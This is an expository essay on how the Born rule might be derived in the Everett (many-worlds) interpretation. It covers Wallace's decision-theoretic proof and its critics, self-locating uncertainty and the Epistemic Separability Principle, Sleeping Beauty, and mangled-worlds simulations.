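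In ordinary decision theory, an agent with orderly preferences acts as if she were maximising expected utility according to some probability function, but that function can be almost anything. She may assign 99/100 to heads on an apparently fair coin without breaking any rule. Wallace adds axioms that leave only one function for quantum bets. State supervenience is the principle that an agent's preferences between acts should depend only on the physical state those acts leave her branch in. Branching indifference is the principle that she shouldn't care about branching as such, so a measurement that splits her without changing anyone's reward is neither good nor bad. Diachronic consistency is the principle that her preferences shouldn't conflict with those of her later selves, so if all of them would be indifferent between two ways of continuing, she should be too.

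Take a particle in the state $\alpha|+\rangle + \beta|-\rangle$. Bet A pays a prize on plus, and bet B pays the same prize on minus. After the payout the agent's successors erase the record of the result, keeping only the prize or the lack of one. They don't mind doing so, since it leaves their rewards alone. The final states are then

$$\text{A:}\quad \alpha\,|\text{prize}\rangle + \beta\,|\text{no prize}\rangle$$

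$$\text{B:}\quad \beta\,|\text{prize}\rangle + \alpha\,|\text{no prize}\rangle$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, the two bets leave the world in the same state. By state supervenience, the agent must value them equally, so plus and minus each get a credence of 1/2. If the amplitudes differ in size, the bets leave the world in different states and the argument no longer applies. This is why Wallace applies symmetry only to branches of equal amplitude. People in two unequal branches may not be able to feel the difference, but swapping the prizes between those branches changes the physical state.

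Unequal weights need one more step. Suppose "up" has weight 2/3, "down" has weight 1/3, and the agent wins on "up":

$$\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,|\text{up}\rangle|\text{prize}\rangle + \sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{no prize}\rangle$$

Her successor in the up-branch now makes an irrelevant measurement with two results, X and Y, of equal amplitude. Each new branch has an amplitude of $\sqrt{2/3} \times \sqrt{1/2} = \sqrt{1/3}$, so the state becomes

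$$\sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|X\rangle|\text{prize}\rangle + \sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|Y\rangle|\text{prize}\rangle + \sqrt{\tfrac13}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\text{no prize}\rangle$$

The three branches have equal amplitude, so by symmetry each gets probability 1/3. The agent wins in two of them, so the bet's utility is 2/3 of the prize's. Branching indifference and diachronic consistency imply that the extra measurement didn't change the bet's value, so the bet was already worth 2/3 before it. Similar splits extend the argument to every rational weight, and continuity extends it to irrational ones.

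Naive branch counters also give "up" a probability of 2/3 once there are three branches, but they give it 1/2 before the split. If someone accepted branching indifference but applied symmetry to all branches regardless of amplitude, the same bet would have two values. Splitting the up-branch would give "up" a probability of 2/3, while splitting the down-branch would leave one up-branch out of three and give it 1/3. Wallace avoids this contradiction because splitting the down-branch produces weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, to which his symmetry argument doesn't apply.

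### Do the axioms assume the answer?

*Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008) makes an early version of this charge against Wallace's 2005 assumption of "equivalence", roughly that acts which assign the same weight to each reward are equally good. It finds this assumption no different from the Born rule. In the 2009 proof, Wallace derives equivalence as a lemma from other axioms, so the dispute is now about those axioms. Jansson, in *Everettian Quantum Mechanics and Physical Probability*, argues that state supervenience can't be defended as a requirement of rationality without already invoking probabilistic notions. *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) finds the formal proof largely correct but questions its use of branching indifference to cover erasure as well. Wallace answers that agents, by definition,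 care only about their rewards. That resolves the objection within the model, but it doesn't show that real people should do the same.

The philosopher David Albert objects by proposing a deliberately silly rule, in which an agent weights each branch by its squared amplitude multiplied by her body mass there, on the grounds that there is more of her in the branches where she is fatter. If this is no sillier than the Born rule, rationality alone can't select the Born rule. Wallace replies that such an agent violates diachronic consistency, because she wants her winning successors to gain weight and her losing ones to diet, although none of them sees any reason to. She might even hire "minders" to enforce it. This seems a good answer to Albert's example. A naive branch counter has the same problem, since she wants her winning successors to make pointless extra measurements.

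The philosopher Huw Price compares the agent to a just ruler who won't let one subject suffer so that others can prosper. Wallace answers that the agent can build much of this concern into her utilities by making bad outcomes count for more. If she refuses to accept any suffering in any branch, however small its weight, she violates continuity, but Wallace concedes that his proof uses continuity mainly to exclude infinite utilities. His reply handles a horror of suffering better than it handles a concern for fairness between successors, because fairness depends on how their fates compare rather than on each fate alone.

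Saunders says that Albert, Price and the physicist Adrian Kent all think some alternative to the Born rule might be rational even if nobody could put it into practice. Wallace gives the same point to an imaginary sceptic and replies that, by this standard, a trader's rational strategy is to buy only shares that will go up. Saunders also mentions the objection that a theorem about betting can't explain why radium has its half-life. He agrees that the theorem can't explain this alone, but holds that branch weights deserve to be called probabilities because they also fill the other roles of chance.

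Dawid and Thébault also object that observers whose records contradict the Born rule should trust their records over the theorem, while observers whose records support the rule don't need a theorem. March replies that the theorem concerns conditional credences, meaning what to expect if the Everett interpretation is true and the system is in a particular quantum state. Observers whose records contradict the Born rule can therefore lose confidence in the interpretation. Without a result of this kind, the interpretation makes no statistical predictions, and ordinary records can't confirm it.

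Wallace supports branching indifference with his argument that branches have no definite number. He adds that branching is constant and uncontrollable, so nobody could act on a preference about it. Dizadji-Bahmani, in *In Defence of Branch Counting in an Everettian Multiverse*, distinguishes the claim that the number is indeterminate from the claim that we can't determine it, and argues that neither is justified. If he is right, Wallace has only the argument from lack of control, which looks weak because an experimenter who knew that a certain detector multiplies branches could install it in the branches where she wins.

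How much this would help the counters depends on what they do with the count. Some add up their successors' welfare, so that two happy successors are better than one. They reject branching indifference, and Wallace would have little left to argue against them. Naive counters take an average, so once they have won they are indifferent to further branching, since a winner who splits in two still wins in both branches. But they have trouble with diachronic consistency. At the outset they would pay for an extra measurement in the up-branch, because it raises the value of the bet from 1/2 to 2/3 of the prize, yet the later self who has to make the measurement would see no point in it. Indexed counters who plan to look at the end would also pay for it. Wallace defends diachronic consistency by arguing that nobody could plan anything amid constant conflict with her later selves. That argument requires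 branching to be common, but not uncountable.

Outcome counting satisfies both axioms but conflicts with state supervenience. If a single three-way measurement produces three branches of equal amplitude, outcome counting gives each a probability of 1/3. Two successive measurements can produce the same state, but outcome counting then assigns probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Wallace thinks agents should ignore how the state was produced because, below a certain fineness of grain, there is no fact about how many steps the branching took. If there were such a fact, this defence of state supervenience would fail, and the case against outcome counting would have to rest on locality.

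## What should an observer expect who does not know which branch they are in?

Wallace's approach doesn't require observers to be uncertain about anything. Vaidman pointed out that after a measurement, observers in a branching universe can be uncertain which branch they are in until they learn the result. Sebens and Carroll (2015), in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, argue that real observers always go through such a period of uncertainty. A detector at room temperature decoheres in less than $10^{-20}$ seconds, while a brain needs tens of milliseconds to process a thought. In between, the detector reads "up" in one branch and "down" in another, but the experimenter, Alice, is in the same physical state in both. She may know the quantum state of the whole universe and still not know which of the two Alices she is.

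This makes the branch-counting problem a case of anthropic reasoning, which concerns what observers should believe about their own place among many.

### Indifference between copies

In 2004, the philosopher Adam Elga discussed a case that doesn't involve quantum mechanics. Dr. Evil, in his base on the moon, learns that philosophers on Earth have built a perfect replica of the base with a perfect replica of him inside. The two have the same experiences and apparent memories. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should give a credence of 1/2 to being on the moon. In general, if a universe contains $N$ observers in the same subjective state and a hypothesis is true of $M$ of them, each should give it a credence of $M/N$.

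Elga had an argument for this. Researchers copy a sleeping man, Al, and also toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads. Let $a$ be Al's credence, on waking, that he is the original. The toss has nothing to do with the copying, so his credence in "heads, and I am the original" is $0.1a$, and his credence in "tails, and I am the copy" is $0.9(1-a)$. Suppose he now learns that one of these two combinations is true. Elga held that this puts him in the same position as someone in a second story, where heads means that only the original wakes up and tails means that only the copy does. In the second story waking up is no evidence about the coin, so the credence in heads stays at 0.1. Therefore

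$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)} = 0.1$$

and the only solution is $a = 1/2$.

If each branch contains one copy of Alice, indifference between the copies seems equivalent to branch counting. In *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*, Carroll and Sebens (2014) consider a measurement whose two results have weights of 1/3 and 2/3. They call it "empirically disastrous" to give each result a credence of 1/2, though this can seem natural because neither Alice can feel the amplitude of her branch.

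### The Epistemic Separability Principle

Sebens and Carroll reply with the case behind Wallace's timing objection, in which only an "up" result leads to a second measurement. Alice keeps her eyes closed while her colleague Bob makes the second measurement, and indifference between branches lowers her credence in "down" from 1/2 to 1/3. But nothing has happened to Alice, her electron or her detector, and the density matrix for Alice and her detector has not changed. Sebens and Carroll see no reason for her to change her credence in what her detector reads.

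They generalise this into the Epistemic Separability Principle. If an observer could be in any of several subsystems, her credence that she is in a particular one should depend only on the states of those subsystems. For quantum measurements they use a special version, ESP-QM, in which her credence in a result depends only on the density matrix of herself and the detector. The state of an electron in the Andromeda galaxy, for example, should make no difference.

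ESP-QM rules out counting, because a distant measurement can change the number of branches. It also leads to the Born rule. Suppose "up" and "down" have equal weight, and a second display shows a heart or a diamond depending on the result. There are two ways to wire it:

$$\Psi_1 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{up}\rangle|\heartsuit\rangle + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\diamondsuit\rangle$$

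$$\Psi_2 = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{up}\rangle|\diamondsuit\rangle + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\,|\text{down}\rangle|\heartsuit\rangle$$

Someone who looks only at the first display finds the same density matrix under both wirings, and so does someone who looks only at the second. Writing $P_1$ and $P_2$ for Alice's credences in the two cases, we get

$$P_1(\text{up}) = P_1(\heartsuit) = P_2(\heartsuit) = P_2(\text{down}) = P_1(\text{down})$$

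The first and third steps hold because the heart appears in exactly those branches, and the other two follow from ESP-QM. Each result therefore gets probability 1/2. This argument fails when the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, because rewiring would change the weight of the heart. In that case, Sebens and Carroll split the heavier branch in two, as Wallace does, but they use ESP-QM where he uses branching indifference, because the extra splitting happens in the surroundings.

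For ordinary duplicates, Sebens and Carroll strengthen the principle by adding that a subsystem's position in space and time is also irrelevant. Swapping Dr. Evil's base with its replica leaves the universe unchanged, so his credence in being on the moon must equal his credence in being on Earth, which is Elga's answer. The same swap doesn't justify equal credence in two branches of different weight, because Sebens and Carroll treat weight as part of a branch's state, a step that a believer in counting would reject.

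### Objections to the principle

The general principle has an exception. Dr. Evil may ignore events on Neptune unless they include the construction of a third base with a third Dr. Evil. Bob's measurement also adds a copy of Alice, so the exception might seem to apply to her too. Sebens and Carroll answer that without the exception, Dr. Evil could never give any credence to being on Neptune, whereas Alice can divide her credence among all her copies without violating ESP-QM. They admit that this does "not fully exonerate the principle" and call their derivation provisional.

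Dawid and Friederich (2019) go further in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, arguing that ESP-QM is not a special case of the general principle and that its only motivation is the empirical success of quantum mechanics, which includes the Born rule. If so, it can't serve as an independent principle from which to derive that rule. The objection seems strong. Once new copies on Neptune can change someone's credences, we need a reason why new copies produced by branching can't. Sebens and Carroll's reason is that the density matrix stays the same, but physicists normally use density matrices because, by the Born rule, they contain everything needed to predict local results.

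Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, doubts that there are two Alices in the first place. The state before she looks can be written in two ways:

$$|\text{Alice}\rangle\big(|\text{up}\rangle + |\text{down}\rangle\big) = |\text{Alice}\rangle|\text{up}\rangle + |\text{Alice}\rangle|\text{down}\rangle$$

The right-hand side contains her name twice, but this is only a fact about "ink on paper". Kent finds it simpler to say that there is one Alice, who has not yet interacted with the detector and isn't uncertain about anything. Sebens and Carroll accept that the two expressions are mathematically identical, but they prefer the second because otherwise whether something has branched would depend on how we divide the world into subsystems. A small part of the detector might be in the same state in both branches, and it would be odd if it had split when considered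 as part of the detector but not when considered alone.

A drawback of this choice is that events in Andromeda then constantly split people on Earth. Kent asks whether they do so instantly and, if so, in which frame of reference, since in relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Sebens and Carroll suggest that the number of copies may depend on the frame, but that the credences don't, because they depend only on the local density matrix. That keeps the predictions the same in every frame, but it makes the copies seem more like a way of describing the state than like people who could wonder which copy they are. Kent makes a similar point about the lack of a definite number of branches. If the division into branches is partly our choice, he argues, it isn't clear which fact Alice is uncertain about. Kent also thinks that if someone found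 an objective rule for dividing the state into branches, it would be simpler to suppose that only one branch, chosen at random with Born-rule probabilities, is real.

Gao (2026) argues in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?* that an observer who is in a branch cannot be uncertain which branch it is. To be in a branch, she must carry a record of the result. If the part of her brain that forms beliefs has access to the record, she knows the result, and if it has no access, that part isn't in any particular branch. The premise that she must carry a record is doubtful, since a prisoner in a windowless cell is in some city even if nothing in his head records which. Gao's definition of being in a branch also includes an observer who is only "appropriately correlated" with the result, but Alice's brain isn't correlated with it either before she looks. This leads back to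 Kent's question of whether she has split.

Tappenden (2017), in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, offers a way to accept part of Kent's picture and keep the principle. He proposes that identical brains in different branches share a single mind, which divides only when the brains receive different stimuli. On this view Alice still has one mind after her body splits, and Tappenden uses this to explain why indifference doesn't apply to her. The proposal also means that Dr. Evil and his replica are one person while their experiences match, which most people will find at least as hard to accept as the Born rule.

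### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be when she wakes? "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she always knew she would wake. "Thirders" say 1/3, because she can't tell the three possible awakenings apart, and if the experiment were repeated many times, a third of all awakenings would follow heads.

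Thirders accept that Beauty's credence in heads should fall from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, although she has learned nothing surprising. This bears on the complaint that naive branch counting gives different answers at different times. Sebens and Carroll think such shifts are common in self-locating belief and don't show irrationality, so they reject Wallace's diachronic consistency. They object to Alice's shift only because something in her surroundings causes it.

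In *Quantum Sleeping Beauty* (2007), the philosopher Peter Lewis used the Sleeping Beauty puzzle to argue against the Everett interpretation. An Everettian who measures one electron, and then a second only if the first is "up", has to give the three branches credences of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Halfers divide their credence among the three awakenings in the same way. Lewis saw no good reason to treat the awakenings differently from the branches, and concluded that the thirder answer, which most philosophers favour, is incompatible with the Everett interpretation. David Papineau and Víctor Durà-Vilà replied in 2009 that one can be both a thirder and an Everettian.

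Sebens and Carroll try to explain how, using a case with both kinds of copy. A measurement with equal weights for "up" and "down" replaces the coin. Beauty wakes once if the result is "down". If it is "up", she wakes twice, with her memory erased in between. The argument with the two displays implies that Monday-up and Monday-down are equally probable, and the argument about Dr. Evil's bases implies the same of Monday-up and Tuesday-up. Each of the three awakenings therefore has probability 1/3, so "up" has probability 2/3, as thirders say.

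Now replace the second awakening with a second measurement. If the first result is "up", another electron decides whether Beauty wakes on Monday or on Tuesday, but she wakes only once in each branch. There are still three possible awakenings, but the second measurement has halved the weight of the two that follow "up". In the earlier case, Beauty's branch had as much weight on Tuesday as on Monday. Sebens and Carroll give each copy a credence proportional to the weight of its branch:

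$$P(\text{copy } i) = \frac{w_i}{w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n}$$

The rule gives these credences in "up", including for a variant in which "up" has a weight of only 0.1:

| If the first result is "up" | Weight of "up" | Counting awakenings | Sebens and Carroll's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty wakes twice in the same branch | 0.5 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A second measurement splits the branch | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
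| Beauty wakes twice in the same branch | 0.1 | 2/3 | 0.2/1.1 ≈ 0.18 |
| A second measurement splits the branch | 0.1 | 2/3 | 0.1 |

This answers Lewis's demand for a difference between the two cases, provided that weight should guide credence. It won't persuade someone who doubts that it should, because the rule relies on ESP-QM.

### Counting only the survivors

One can also keep equal probability per branch and ask whether every branch still contains observers to count. Strasberg, Schindler and colleagues (2026), in *Approximate Decoherence, Recoherence and Records in Isolated Quantum Systems*, quote Kent's complaint that Everettians may not neglect observations in low-weight branches "unless we add further structure to the theory". The economist Robin Hanson had proposed such a structure in *When Worlds Collide* (2003), and claimed that it follows from the Schrödinger equation alone.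 After enough splitting, a branch may become so small that leftover interference from a much larger branch dominates what happens inside it. Hanson calls such a branch "mangled", supposes that its observers die or lose their memories, and counts the remaining branches equally.

The ten-run experiment, with weights of 0.9 for "up" and 0.1 for "down", shows how this could work. A branch with more ups has more weight, so a minimum weight for survival is also a minimum number of ups:

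| Ups needed to survive | Surviving branches | Share in which the first electron was "up" |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 100% |
| 9 | 11 | 91% |
| 8 | 56 | 82% |
| 7 | 176 | 74% |
| 0 | 1,024 | 50% |

Counting the survivors gives nearly the Born-rule value of 90% if the threshold lies just below the branches with nine ups. The middle of the total weight falls among these nine-up branches, since heavier branches hold 35% of the weight and lighter ones 26%. Similarly, in Hanson's general result, the survivors follow the Born rule if the threshold is much closer to the branch size at the middle of the total weight than to the size at the middle of the count. Other thresholds give quite different frequencies, as the table shows, so the proposal depends on showing that physics puts the threshold in the right place.

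A related effect appears in computer simulations. *Shearing Off the Tree* (Strasberg and Schindler, 2026), first circulated in 2023, solves the Schrödinger equation exactly for an isolated system with two broad conditions, 0 and 1. A matrix of random numbers governs how the system moves between them. A history is the sequence of conditions at successive times. Because 250 steps allow about $10^{75}$ histories, Strasberg and Schindler grouped them by the number of ones. They used systems with 250 and 25,000 fully distinct states (dimensions).

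When the two conditions were equally probable, no clear pattern appeared after 25 steps. After 250 steps, only histories with close to the expected number of ones remained free of interference. In a more telling test, condition 1 had a Born-rule probability of 0.8. Most possible sequences have about 125 ones, but the histories that remained free of interference had about 200, as the Born rule predicts. The others "recohered", meaning they interfered strongly again and so could not contain stable records. The pattern broke down when the coupling between the two conditions was very strong. Strasberg and Schindler are "sceptical" that the effect explains the Born rule in general, but they write that they don't know.

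The January 2026 paper by Strasberg and colleagues extends this to systems with 600 and 60,000 dimensions, over 25, 100 and 200 steps. They made the steps short enough for each condition to influence the next, so the runs were no longer like independent coin tosses. Histories with frequencies that the Born rule makes very improbable again recohered strongly. They describe the pattern as close to Hanson's mangled worlds, but conclude that "the derivation of Born's rule remains an open problem".

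The resemblance to Hanson's idea is only partial. If ones have a probability of 0.8, a history of 250 ones has more weight than any other single history, so it would be the last to fall below Hanson's threshold. In the simulations, however, it belongs to the groups that recohere. In the case with equal probabilities, interference started to grow about one standard deviation from the expected frequency. By the Born rule, roughly a third of all experiments should fall outside that range, so if observers vanished there, the survivors would also see too little scatter in their results.

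Scale may be the biggest obstacle. The simulated histories recohere because they far outnumber the dimensions available to keep them apart. Carroll and Sebens cite an estimate of at least $e^{10^{120}}$ dimensions for the observable universe, and producing that many histories would take about $10^{120}$ successive two-way splits. A laboratory series of a million measurements involves far fewer splits, yet its results follow the Born rule. Strasberg and colleagues say they don't know whether such long histories matter in cosmology.

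They also find that far more histories can be nearly free of interference with one another than can leave reliable records. Anyone who hopes to recover the Born rule by counting histories will have to decide which of these two kinds to count.

### Many copies in one branch

Sleeping Beauty's two awakenings in one branch have a counterpart in cosmology. If space is large enough, a single branch may contain many observers with identical experiences. The physicist Don Page showed that the Born rule is incomplete in this case. The rule assigns probabilities to questions about the quantum state, such as whether a particular observer's electron will be found "up", but "will I see up?" is not such a question for an observer who doesn't know which copy she is.

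Suppose there are two copies in one branch, and the weight of "up" is 0.9 for the first copy's electron and 0.1 for the second's. If an observer has credence $c$ in being the first copy, her credence in seeing "up" should be

$$0.9c + 0.1(1-c) = 0.1 + 0.8c$$

This can be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, and the weights do not determine $c$. Indifference sets $c$ at 1/2, so "up" also gets 1/2. Sebens and Carroll's rule gives the same answer, because both copies are on the same branch and so have the same weight.

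The choice of rule matters even more when branches differ in population. Suppose one branch has weight 0.99 and contains a single copy of an observer, while another has weight 0.01 and contains a million copies. Sebens and Carroll's rule multiplies weight by population, so the observer should be 99.99% confident of being in the second branch. A halfer would give each branch a credence equal to its weight and then divide that credence among its copies, so the second branch would get only 1%. Both rules agree with the Born rule when every branch contains one copy, so ordinary laboratory statistics can't distinguish between them.

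In some theories of the early universe, the number of copies grows without limit. Sebens and Carroll consider a branch where it grows as $e^{\omega t}$ while the amplitude shrinks as $e^{-\gamma t}$, so that the weight shrinks as $e^{-2\gamma t}$. The total to be compared with other branches is then proportional to

$$\int e^{(\omega - 2\gamma)t}\,dt$$

which is finite only if $\gamma > \omega/2$. If the number of copies doubles every second, for example, the weight must fall by more than half every second. Otherwise the total is infinite and the rule gives no probability at all. Cosmologists call the search for a rule that still works in such cases the measure problem.
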